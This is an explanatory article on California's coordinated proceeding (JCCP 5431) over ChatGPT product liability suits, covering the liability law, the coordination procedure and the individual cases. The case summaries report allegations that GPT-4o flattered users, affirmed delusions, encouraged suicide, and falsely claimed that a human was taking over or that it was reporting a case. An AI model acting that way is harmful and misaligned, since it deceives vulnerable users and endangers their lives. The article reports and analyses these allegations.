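# The California Coordination Proceeding for ChatGPT Product Liability Lawsuits (JCCP 5431)

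## What the lawsuits claim and how California groups cases

The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases are lawsuits in California's state courts by people who say that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, drove them or their relatives to suicide, delusion or violence. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to put twelve of the suits before one judge. Judge Ethan P. Schulman of the same court now hears them. The proceeding is No. 5431 in the state's series of Judicial Council Coordination Proceedings (JCCPs), and by 1 December 2026 it had grown to 33 suits.

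California courts can bring related civil suits from different counties before a single judge, a procedure called coordination. Each suit stays separate, with its own plaintiff, case number and judgment. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers five suits from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda, against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Judges have also used coordination for suits over breast implants, smokeless tobacco and clergy misconduct, according to *Civil Case Coordination* (2014), a fact sheet from the Judicial Council of California, the policy-making body of the state's courts.

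### GPT-4o and sycophancy

ChatGPT is an application that uses a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation plausibly. OpenAI has replaced the model several times. GPT-4o was the main one from May 2024 until August 2025, when GPT-5 succeeded it. The lawyers who asked for coordination wrote in a memorandum of 14 November 2025, in the same San Francisco Superior Court file as the order, that all eight suits in their request alleged harm in connection with GPT-4o and that the deaths and injuries arose in or after April 2025.

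AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters users and agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good. The usual explanation is that developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, acknowledging that the model's answers had become too flattering. The company later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

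The plaintiffs allege that sycophancy is a lasting feature of ChatGPT's design, not just the result of one bad update, which could account for only a few days of anyone's conversations. They say it is one of several features that made people psychologically dependent on the chatbot. The others they list are a memory that stored intimate details from earlier chats, mannerisms that imitated human empathy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and round-the-clock availability, which let the chatbot crowd out other people. These remain allegations, and each plaintiff would have to prove how far any one feature contributed to a particular death.

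### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

The plaintiffs in the eight suits in the original request make nearly the same legal claims. All of them claim strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices, and allege both a defective design and a failure to warn. Relatives of people who died also claim wrongful death.

Strict product liability makes the supplier of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, without proof that anyone was careless. It applies only to products, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is one. In its filings, OpenAI calls the chatbot "a software-based service", according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the claim survives that objection, a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of the two ways the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*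 (1978).

The consumer-expectation test requires the plaintiff to show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, either in its intended use or in some other use that the maker could reasonably have foreseen. The risk-benefit test requires the plaintiff to show that the design caused the injury, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof helps plaintiffs a good deal because the defendant has the engineering records. To compare risks and benefits, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer alternative, and the alternative's drawbacks for the product and its users.

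Plaintiffs cannot freely choose between the two tests. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court reserved the consumer-expectation test for cases in which users know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect, and left more technical design questions to the risk-benefit test. One of its examples for the consumer-expectation test was a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight. A chatbot does not fit clearly into either category. Most users would presumably have a firm view on whether it should encourage a suicidal teenager, but few could say what in its training produces such an answer, or what else would change if OpenAI trained it differently. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have reason to argue both tests.

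A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In a strict-liability claim for failure to warn, the plaintiff must show that the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science available at the time, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised the risk, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the harm. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could foster dependency and did not warn users or the parents of minors.

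Negligence claims concern the company's conduct rather than the product. The plaintiff has to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing, or warning about ChatGPT, and that this failure caused the injury. Because negligence doesn't require ChatGPT to count as a product, plaintiffs can fall back on it if strict liability fails. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a short analysis on a University of Minnesota law journal site, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. Causation can be hard to prove because a defendant can point to an illness that began before the person used the chatbot, or to other events in the person's life, and these differ from one plaintiff to the next.

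In four of the eight suits, the plaintiffs also plead negligence per se, which allows a court to presume carelessness when a defendant breaches a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm. They rely on section 401(a) of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, also cite the manslaughter statute. The families use these criminal statutes to set the standard of care in a civil case.

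When someone has died, California law allows two kinds of claim. In a wrongful death action, surviving relatives seek compensation for their own loss, such as the loss of the dead person's support and companionship. In a survival action, a "successor in interest", usually an heir, brings the claim the dead person could have brought if still alive, for harm suffered before death. The same parent or spouse often brings both, which is why the case titles describe so many plaintiffs as suing "individually and as successor-in-interest". In either action, the family still has to prove a defect or negligence in one of the ways described above.

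Five of the eight suits concern a death. The memorandum's summaries also list wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who are alive and suing for their own injuries, but its later count of wrongful death suits leaves them out.

The claim over unfair business practices rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the practice and cannot recover damages. A judge can order only restitution (the return of money) and an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). For a bereaved family, restitution may be no more than a subscription fee. The injunction matters more because it could require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works for everybody.

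### How coordination works, step by step

Sections 404 to 404.9 of the Code of Civil Procedure establish the coordination procedure, and rules 3.501 to 3.550 of the California Rules of Court give the details. It starts with a petition to the Chair of the Judicial Council, who is the Chief Justice of California. Section 404 (reproduced in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 404*) allows a petition by the presiding judge of a court where one of the suits is pending, by all the plaintiffs or all the defendants in any one suit, or by a single party who has first obtained the presiding judge's permission. The plaintiffs in one suit can therefore start the process for all the suits without asking the parties in the others.

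The petitioner must show that the suits are complex and that they meet the standards for coordination. Under rule 3.400, a complex suit needs exceptional management by a judge to avoid unnecessary burdens on the court and the parties, for example because it may involve many difficult pretrial motions or many witnesses. Mass tort claims, in which many people allege injury from the same product or event, are provisionally treated as complex. Parties to simpler suits instead use section 403 and apply directly to the court where they want the suits heard.

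The Chair then assigns a coordination motion judge, or authorises the presiding judge of a court to assign one. This judge decides only whether the suits are complex and belong together. The assignment should take 30 to 60 days, according to *Civil Case Coordination*, the Judicial Council of California's online guide. The suits continue in the meantime because a petition does not by itself halt them. Once the assignment order is on file in a suit, the court may not begin a trial or enter judgment in that suit. The motion judge can also stay (halt) the other steps in a suit until the decision on coordination.

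Any party to an included action, meaning a suit that the petition covers, may file papers for or against coordination up to nine court days before the hearing. New suits are often filed while a petition is pending, and State Rules' *Rule 3.531. Potential add-on case* covers them. A party to an included action who is also a party to the new suit, or whose lawyer appears in it, must promptly notify the motion judge, the Chair and the other parties of it. The new suit then counts as an included action for the hearing if everyone agrees or the motion judge orders it. The petitioners in JCCP 5431 began with eight suits, and four of the twelve in the order were added through such notices.

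At the hearing the motion judge asks whether putting all the suits before one judge "will promote the ends of justice". Section 404.1, whose wording dates from 1972 in Public.Law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 404.1*, contains seven factors for the judge to take into account:

1. whether the common question of fact or law predominates and is significant to the litigation;
2. the convenience of the parties, the witnesses and the lawyers;
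3. how far each suit has progressed, and the work the lawyers have already done;
4. the efficient use of court buildings and staff;
5. the courts' calendars;
6. the drawbacks of duplicate or inconsistent rulings, orders and judgments;
7. how likely the suits are to settle without further litigation if the judge refuses coordination.

The legislature did not assign weights to these factors. Only the first concerns what the suits are about; the rest concern logistics, timing and consistency. The parties' consent is not a factor, so a plaintiff who would rather stay in the original court can object but cannot block coordination. Two sets of plaintiffs objected in JCCP 5431, but Murphy coordinated their suits along with the others.

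A motion judge who grants the petition orders the suits coordinated and reports this to the Chair. The order may recommend a court as the site. If the suits come from counties under different appellate courts, the judge must also choose one of those courts to review the whole proceeding, as section 404.2 and the Judicial Council of California's *Rule 3.505. Appellate review* (2026) require. The petitioner files the order in every included action, which automatically stops all proceedings in that action. The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 3.529. Order granting or denying coordination* (2025) allows the motion judge to make orders while the action is stopped if there is good cause, such as an urgent need to protect a party's rights, but not to start a trial or enter judgment.

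A party who thinks the decision is wrong can ask the reviewing court for a writ of mandate, an order directing the lower court to rule differently. Section 404.6, in Justia's *2009 California Code of Civil Procedure* (2009), sets the deadline at 20 days after service of written notice of the order, and the superior court can extend it by up to ten days.

The Chair next assigns a coordination trial judge or again delegates the choice to a presiding judge, which takes about three weeks. The Chair considers the recommended site but doesn't have to follow it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Rule 3.540. Order assigning coordination trial judge* (2026), the new judge has, upon assignment, every power over each suit that a judge of its home court would have. Most of the trial judge's work comes before any trial. Within 45 days, the judge must hold a first conference with all the lawyers.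 There the judge can appoint some of them as liaisons for the rest, set timetables for motions and for discovery (the exchange of documents and sworn answers), and arrange for early decisions on questions of law.

Under section 404.4, a party to a later suit, or the presiding judge of the court where it is pending, can ask the coordination trial judge to add it to the proceeding. The trial judge applies the same seven factors. The rule on these add-on cases, in State Rules' *Chapter 4 · Parties and Actions*, specifically requires the judge to consider one of them, how far the suits have developed and what work the lawyers have done, and a suit is harder to add after the main witnesses have testified.

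California's coordination rules took effect in 1974, but until 2025 none expressly covered how a judge should close a whole proceeding. The Civil and Small Claims Advisory Committee's *Civil Practice and Procedure* identified the gap and proposed letting the trial judge end a proceeding once the parties have had its intended benefit, for instance because most of the suits have settled. The new rule, 3.546, took effect on 1 July 2025 through the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025).

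### Consolidation, class actions and federal multidistrict litigation

In California practice, consolidation unites suits pending in the same county, so a San Francisco judge could have consolidated the five San Francisco suits but not the seven from elsewhere. News reports and lawyers' bulletins often use "consolidated" for the coordination of all the ChatGPT suits. *Case Update*, from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, uses the word too.

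Consolidation can also merge suits more fully than coordination does. If a judge consolidates suits for all purposes, including trial, then under the Judicial Council of California's *Rule 3.350. Consolidation of cases* (2026) the parties file every later document in one lead case, ordinarily the one with the lowest number, and the suits end in a single judgment. In a coordination proceeding, each suit gets its own judgment under its original title and number, so one family can lose while another wins.

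A class action differs more fundamentally, because most of the people it affects never sue. One or a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in a defined group, and in a class action for damages the outcome binds all members who do not opt out. A judge must therefore first certify the class, which requires finding that common questions predominate over individual ones. Judges seldom make that finding in personal injury cases, where the cause and extent of the harm vary from person to person. Coordination is less demanding. The cases must share a common question, but whether it predominates is only one of the factors the motion judge weighs, and the result binds only people who have sued. Each plaintiff in JCCP 5431 keeps their own lawyer and decides individually whether to settle.

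A JCCP is most similar to federal multidistrict litigation (MDL). Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407, a panel of seven federal judges can transfer suits from different federal districts to one judge, called the transferee judge. The panel can transfer only federal suits, so it has no power over the California state suits against OpenAI. Suits in an MDL must share a question of fact, whereas a shared question of law is enough in California.

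The larger difference is that a federal transfer covers only pretrial proceedings, not trial. When those proceedings end, if not sooner, the panel must return each surviving suit to the district it came from. Transferee judges used to avoid this by permanently assigning the suits to themselves, until the US Supreme Court ended the practice in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998). California's statute has no such limit. Section 404.1 describes one judge hearing the suits "for all purposes", including trial.

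The two systems differ less in practice than in their written rules. Most suits in federal MDLs settle or fail before returning to their original courts, and the transferee judge can try suits that began in the judge's own district, or others if the parties consent. In California, coordination "for all purposes" allows one judge to try all the suits but does not require it. The Court of Appeal held in *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), the breast implant litigation, that coordinated suits need not all go to trial in one place. A coordination trial judge may return a suit, or a separable part of one, to its home court at any time.

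The remaining difference between a federal MDL and a California coordination is the effect of an objection. In an MDL, if a party from another district objects to trial before the transferee judge, the suit goes back to that district. Under State Rules' *Rule 3.542. Remand of action or claim*, a California judge may send a suit back over any party's objection only on evidence that the circumstances relevant to coordination have materially changed. A Los Angeles family in JCCP 5431 therefore has no right to a trial before a Los Angeles judge, and OpenAI could oppose the family's request for one. The family might still get a trial in Los Angeles, because the coordination trial judge can schedule trials anywhere in the state.

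## August to November 2025: eight lawsuits and a request to coordinate them

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of the eight suits in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. On 6 November, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more for other families and users. On 14 November, they asked the Judicial Council to coordinate all eight, including the Raines' suit, which by then another firm was handling alone.

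Both groups had already sued over Character.AI, a service whose users converse with invented characters. They filed that suit in October 2024 and call it the country's first wrongful death suit against an AI company. They later represented five more families with claims against Character.AI. In all these suits they apply ordinary product liability law to software, treating the chatbot as a manufactured product and the way it converses as part of its design.

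### The eight suits

All eight suits include claims of strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices, so the table leaves those out. The lawyers' memorandum to the Judicial Council contains errors, which the table corrects using the plaintiffs' filings and the details that Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced on 6 November.

| Suit and filing date | County | User and age | Alleged harm | Further claims | Lawyers in mid-November 2025 |
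|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine, 26 August 2025 | San Francisco | Adam Raine, 16 | Dependence on ChatGPT as a confidant, then suicide | Wrongful death; survival action | Edelson PC |
| Shamblin, 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles | Zane Shamblin, 23 | Isolation from family, then suicide | Wrongful death; survival action; negligence per se (aiding suicide, manslaughter) | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project; The Lanier Law Firm |
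| Fox, 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles | Joseph Ceccanti, 48 | Delusions, then suicide | Wrongful death; survival action; negligence per se (aiding suicide) | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |
| Madden, 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles | Hannah Madden, 32 | Mental health crisis and financial ruin | None | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |
| Brooks, 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles | Allan Brooks, 48 | Delusions; damage to career, finances and relationships | None | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |
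| Lacey, 6 November 2025 | San Francisco | Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Psychological dependence, then suicide | Wrongful death; survival action; negligence per se (aiding suicide) | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |
| Enneking, 6 November 2025 | San Francisco | Joshua Enneking, 26 | Months of conversations that encouraged suicide, then suicide | Wrongful death; survival action; negligence per se (aiding suicide) | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |
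| Irwin, 6 November 2025 | San Francisco | Jacob Irwin, 30 | Delusions and a psychological breakdown | None | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |

The lawyers give Joshua Enneking's age as both 32 and 26 in the memorandum. Their announcement has 26, and Hannah Madden is 32, so somebody probably copied the wrong age from her entry. Their wrongful death entries for Madden and Irwin are also mistakes, since both are alive. Tech Justice Law, as the group also calls itself, mentions only strict liability, negligence and unfair competition on its page about Irwin's suit.

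Christopher and Alicia Shamblin sued over the death of their son Zane, who lived in Texas. They allege that GPT-4o drew him away from the people close to him by generating messages that built intense trust, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Their complaint includes a transcript of his last conversation with the chatbot, which lasted about four hours before he died. They say the chatbot's replies included praise for his preparations and repeated questions about whether he was ready. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT displayed a false message that a human was taking over the conversation, and that the chatbot then continued it. The Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter.

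Allan Brooks's suit concerns a delusion but no death. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks founded a recruiting business in Ontario, had no history of mental illness and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for e-mails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi. Over the next few weeks the conversation grew into a supposed new theory of numbers, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics" and presented as able to break the encryption that protects global payments. Brooks alleges that he asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real and that ChatGPT reassured him every time. He spent over 300 hours on the theory in 21 days and used ChatGPT to draft warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. He stopped believing the theory after he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put its chance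 of being true at close to zero. He says his career, finances and relationships had already been damaged by then.

### How Tech Justice Law Project left the Raine suit

Tech Justice Law Project helped to bring the Raine suit and issued an announcement, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), on the day of filing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) named both the group and Edelson PC, a firm best known for privacy suits against technology companies, as the family's lawyers. By 14 November, Edelson alone represented the family. The petitioners' lawyers disclosed the change in their memorandum but did not say when or why it happened.

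The two sides give different accounts of how the suit began. According to the memorandum, Tech Justice Law Project investigated the case in the summer of 2025, built it largely on its work against Character.AI, brought in Edelson as co-counsel, and helped with every aspect of preparing and filing the original complaint. Edelson, on its website, takes credit for the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI and says it "didn't piggyback on existing litigation". The news report confirms that both firms appeared for the family but does not show who did the work. The question has some practical importance because a judge choosing lawyers to lead for all the plaintiffs will usually ask who developed the case.

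The split also explains why the Raines were not among the petitioners. Judge Murphy's order in the San Francisco Superior Court names the plaintiffs in the seven November suits as the petitioners. Plaintiffs in one suit can petition for all, so lawyers who no longer represented the Raines could still propose to move their suit, the oldest of the eight. The Raines later opposed the petition.

### The petition and the case for complex status

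The Judicial Council received the petition on 14 November 2025 under the title "In re: ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation". The title summarized the lawyers' main argument, that one product had harmed eight people in the same way. By February the court was using the present title, which names the type of legal claim but not the type of harm.

The lawyers first had to show that the suits were complex, and they gave three reasons. They called the eight suits a mass tort, which would make them provisionally complex. The law on chatbots was new, with almost no appellate decisions to follow, so they expected many difficult motions before trial. They also expected a great deal of evidence, including testimony from about 60 witnesses.

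Eight suits are few for a mass tort. To make up for that, the lawyers wrote that they were investigating "dozens" of other potential claims, which a judge had no way to check. The novelty of the legal questions is a better reason to coordinate the suits, though precedent doesn't require it. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2017), also cited as *Ford Motor Warranty Cases*, Justice Grimes rejected the idea that suits must raise difficult or novel questions to be complex. She pointed to an earlier case in which a large number of represented parties, in related suits in different counties, had been enough. The Ford litigation involved hundreds of routine suits, whereas the few ChatGPT suits raised questions that hardly anyone had litigated. They were also already pending in two counties, which is a factor judges must consider under the rule.

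### How two appeal courts treated differences between cases

To argue for coordination, the lawyers had to answer the objection that each plaintiff's story is different. They relied on two Court of Appeal decisions that had addressed the same objection.

The first concerned breast implants. Manufacturers counted about 600 suits in more than 20 counties, and their opponents conceded at least 300. Judge Robert O'Neill of San Diego refused to coordinate them. He found that common questions did not predominate, because the suits involved different implants, designs, warnings, defendants, theories of defect, modes of failure and injuries. A unanimous panel reversed him and ordered coordination in *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court (Hogan)* (1992), in an opinion by Justice Froehlich.

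Froehlich mainly argued that O'Neill had misunderstood how flexible coordination is. The coordinating judge can try issues separately, hold hearings in several parts of the state and send unusual suits back to their home courts. About 60 of the suits were mainly against doctors, who complained that they would have to keep pace with the manufacturers. Froehlich told them to raise that with the coordinating judge. The suits all alleged that an implant was defective and mostly made the same legal claims, and he was "absolutely satisfied" that the lawyers would prepare them better together. He wrote that every decision on coordination is a prediction, and that if his own prediction proved wrong, the coordinating judge could change or partly end the coordination.

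In the Ford litigation, buyers of cars with the same type of transmission sued under California's lemon law, which requires a manufacturer to replace or buy back a car it cannot repair after a reasonable number of attempts. One judge coordinated about 470 of the suits. Six months later Kenneth Freeman, the judge assigned to run them, refused to add another 467 because each depended on what had gone wrong with a particular car and how the dealer had tried to fix it.

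Grimes reversed Freeman's decision because Freeman had in effect overruled the first judge, who had already found suits of this kind suitable for coordination, and because he had misapplied the seven factors. Every buyer needed the same evidence about the transmission's design and Ford's knowledge of its faults, as the buyers' own lawyers had acknowledged in a joint report to the court. Gathering that evidence once was still useful even though repair histories differed.

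In their memorandum, the petitioners' lawyers use both decisions fairly on the central point, that individual differences do not rule out coordination. But they write that the plaintiffs in *McGhan* sought coordination, when the manufacturers sought it and lawyers for plaintiffs argued against it. They also leave out that Ford asked for coordination in the second case over the buyers' objections. Neither the error nor the omission changes the law.

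The lawyers also write that the court in *McGhan* rejected O'Neill's finding on common questions. This slightly overstates the opinion, in which Froehlich found no fault with O'Neill's assessment of how far the suits had issues in common but disagreed with him about what followed from it. Grimes later summarised *McGhan* much as the lawyers do. The lawyers are more selective in quoting Froehlich's remark that coordination lets one administrator organise the litigation "for the benefit of all". It comes from a passage about delay, in which he accepted that coordination might slow down some cases and called this "a modest price to pay".

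The first ground in the Ford decision does not help the petitioners, because it depended on an earlier order covering nearly identical suits, and in November 2025 no judge had yet coordinated any suit against OpenAI. The petitioners can rely on the second ground, but both courts were dealing with hundreds of suits, and the more suits there were, the more they expected coordination to save.

### Whether common questions predominate

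On the first of the seven factors, the lawyers argue that all eight suits involve the same product, the same version of it and the same defendants. They acknowledge that five suits concern deaths, that two of the users were minors, and that the pleadings differ over negligence per se and manslaughter, but write that there are "no other, appreciable differences". *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces this list of differences with the warning that the motion is "a partisan presentation". The warning is apt because the list omits most of the differences that could matter at trial.

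GPT-4o changed several times in the months at issue. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, before OpenAI released an update that made the model excessively flattering, which it withdrew at the end of that month. Brooks's conversations about mathematics took place in May, after the withdrawal. He alleges that a series of updates turned a useful tool into a harmful one, and he points to the larger memory that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in April. That larger memory can have played little part in the Raine case, although the lawyers list persistent memory first among the features the suits share.

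The kind of harm also varies. In the memorandum, the lawyers attribute an "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, which their own accounts elsewhere do not support. Tech Justice Law's page on Amaurie Lacey describes a teenager who became dependent on ChatGPT and withdrew from other people, and does not mention delusions. The Raines' complaint, quoted in Duffy's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (2025), describes a chatbot that became "the only confidant who understood Adam".

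This matters under the risk-benefit test because the safer alternative that jurors consider depends on the harm. McGuireWoods reports that the Shamblins argue ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm and passed the user to real help. That safeguard would rarely have been triggered during Brooks's weeks of conversation about number theory. Brooks instead asks for a hard stop when a user appears deluded. OpenAI could fairly reply that it is harder for a program to tell a deluded amateur from an enthusiastic one than to recognise talk of suicide. Jurors could find one design defective and the other acceptable without contradicting themselves.

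The largest gap is medical history, which the memorandum does not give for any of the eight users. The lawyers write in its background section that chatbots may worsen an existing mental illness or contribute to a new one. Those are different injuries, and a defendant would answer them differently. Brooks says he had no history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law writes that Joseph Ceccanti was among the earliest users of ChatGPT and had no problems with it until GPT-4o arrived. A breakdown after a long period of harmless use is some evidence that the change of model mattered, but it would not exclude other causes. If a plaintiff was already ill, OpenAI will ask what would have happened anyway.

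Several suits share scientific questions about causation. The Fox, Madden, Brooks and Irwin suits all raise the question of whether a chatbot can cause delusions, and the same experts could testify on it in all four. The five death suits share the question of whether a chatbot can contribute to suicide. A jury would have to settle these general questions before deciding whether ChatGPT caused a particular person's injury. Only the Lacey and Raine families can argue that OpenAI should have warned parents, because Lacey was 17 and Raine was 16.

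Reused text is another reason to treat similarities between the complaints as weak evidence that the facts are similar. Brooks's amended complaint blames ChatGPT for "loss of her job and apartment" and elsewhere refers to a "fatal injury" in California, but Brooks is a living man in Ontario. His lawyers evidently reused text from other suits. The first phrase would fit Hannah Madden, whom Tech Justice Law describes as a self-sufficient professional brought to financial ruin. Such reuse is normal when one team drafts seven complaints at once.

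OpenAI's own conduct is a better argument for common questions, and the lawyers say surprisingly little about it in the memorandum. Tech Justice Law Project alleges in the Brooks complaint that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that this compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the model mainly with single questions. GPT-4o had perfect scores on some of these tests, including the one on instructions for self-harm, but people were using it in long conversations. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. None of this depends on who the user was, so every plaintiff would need the same test records and want to question the same managers.

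Three of the suits, spread across both counties, allege that ChatGPT promised human help that did not exist. The Shamblins allege that it sent a false message saying a human was taking over. Tech Justice Law writes that ChatGPT had told Joshua Enneking that the company would escalate detailed talk of imminent suicide so that police could intervene, and that on the day he died he gave it such details and nobody came. Brooks alleges that when he asked ChatGPT to report his case to OpenAI, it falsely replied that it was doing so. The questions of how ChatGPT came to make these promises and whether OpenAI knew have the same answers, or nearly the same, in a death suit and a delusion suit.

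The lawyers overstate how similar the cases are, but the cases are similar enough to coordinate. Common questions probably predominate before trial, when the parties are arguing over the law and gathering OpenAI's records, but questions specific to each case would take up much more of the time at trial. Whether common questions predominate is only one factor in deciding on coordination, and the cases could still be tried separately.

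### Convenience, timing and consistency

The lawyers argue that coordination would be more convenient because witnesses would not have to give the same testimony in several suits. This is a real advantage for OpenAI's engineers and managers, but it was smaller than one might expect from the original eight suits. The same two groups represented seven of the plaintiffs and had little reason to question one engineer seven times. Most of the benefit came from including Edelson and any other firm that sued later.

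Coordination did much less for the families. Of the eight users, only Adam Raine lived in California. The others were from Texas, Oregon, North Carolina, Georgia, Florida, Wisconsin and Ontario, so most relatives and doctors would have to travel or testify remotely whichever California court heard the suit. Neither *McGhan* nor the Ford decision gives much weight to travel before trial. Froehlich suggested sharing documents by computer network and fax, and 25 years later Grimes thought electronic filing and hearings by telephone or video had made such travel even less of a concern.

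The factor on how far the suits had progressed was more favourable to the seven plaintiffs who sued in November than to the Raines. The petitioners' lawyers wrote that nobody had yet filed an answer or a motion that could end a suit, and that discovery had not begun in any of them. The November suits were eight days old, so coordination could hardly waste work on them. The Raines had sued 80 days before the petition, and MLex's *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025) reported that they had filed an amended complaint in October. The petitioners' lawyers had left the Raines' suit, and their description of its progress would be eleven weeks old when Judge Murphy heard the petition.

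The lawyers discuss convenience and the efficient use of the courts together, arguing that coordination would save judges from repeatedly deciding much the same motions. On the courts' calendars, they say that each suit would otherwise need its own timetable, conferences, motion hearings and trial. They give no figures for either court's workload. Only two courts were involved, and the lawyers had themselves divided the November suits between them. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, but in the Brooks complaint the lawyers justify suing in Los Angeles by saying that the defendants do business there and that some of the wrongful conduct took place there. Had they filed all seven suits in San Francisco, a judge there could have consolidated them with the Raines' suit without the Judicial Council's involvement.

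Their better argument was that they expected to file more suits for California residents in various counties, and other firms could do the same. By the end of January, plaintiffs had indeed also sued in San Diego and Alameda. Two judges could have managed eight suits in two counties by keeping in touch, as O'Neill had proposed for the implant suits, though Froehlich doubted that voluntary cooperation would work on that scale.

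The lawyers conceded that the prospects of settlement were hard to judge so early. They were much more definite about the risk of inconsistent rulings, which is the most persuasive part of the petition. They wrote that OpenAI would probably file a demurrer in every suit on the same grounds, including the First Amendment, and that both sides would try to exclude each other's experts. No product liability case over a chatbot had gone to trial, and the only others pending were in federal courts in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so a California judge would have almost no precedent to follow. Judges in Los Angeles and San Francisco could easily have disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product, and the appeals would have gone to different districts of the Court of Appeal.

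The lawyers' claim that such conflicts are "virtually inevitable" without coordination goes too far. A published decision by any district of the Court of Appeal binds trial judges throughout California unless another district disagrees, so one early appeal might have settled the main questions for everyone. But that might have taken years, and a single trial judge can give all the plaintiffs an answer much sooner.

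They may not like the answer, as the implant litigation showed. Two years after ordering coordination, the Court of Appeal agreed with the judge in charge of the coordinated suits that the plaintiffs could not sue the manufacturers in strict liability for defective design (*Artiglio v. Superior Court (McGhan Medical Corp.)*, Froehlich, 1994).

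## December 2025 to February 2026: the hearing and the order

Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) report in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that the Judicial Council assigned the petition to a coordination motion judge in December 2025, with a hearing on 30 January 2026. Judge Murphy conducted the hearing. The assignment took at most 47 days, which is no longer than usual.

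The eight suits continued in the meantime. On 25 November, eleven days after the petition, OpenAI set out its defence to the Raines' suit in a court filing. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and wrote that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also wrote that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. The petitioners had described all eight suits as in their infancy, but this was less true of the Raines' suit by the time Murphy read the petition.

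### Four added suits and one left out

In January, Murphy received notice of four more suits against OpenAI. The first notice, on 2 January, was of a suit that First County Bank had filed in San Francisco on 11 December as executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old from Greenwich, Connecticut. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's paranoid delusions for months and led him to see his mother as an enemy (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*).

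Two more notices arrived on 26 January. Darian DeCruise, a college student in Georgia, had sued in San Diego. He alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he was a prophet and that this led to psychosis and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, according to the OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database. Stephanie Gray had sued in Los Angeles over the suicide of her son Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado. She alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and encouraged him to end his life, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*.

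The last notice came on 29 January, the day before the hearing, and concerned a suit filed in Alameda by John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area. Jacquez has schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with mood disturbances, and says he had been stable since 2019. According to Dupré's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years*, he alleges that GPT-4o reinforced delusions that repeatedly put him in hospital and that OpenAI failed to warn users of such risks.

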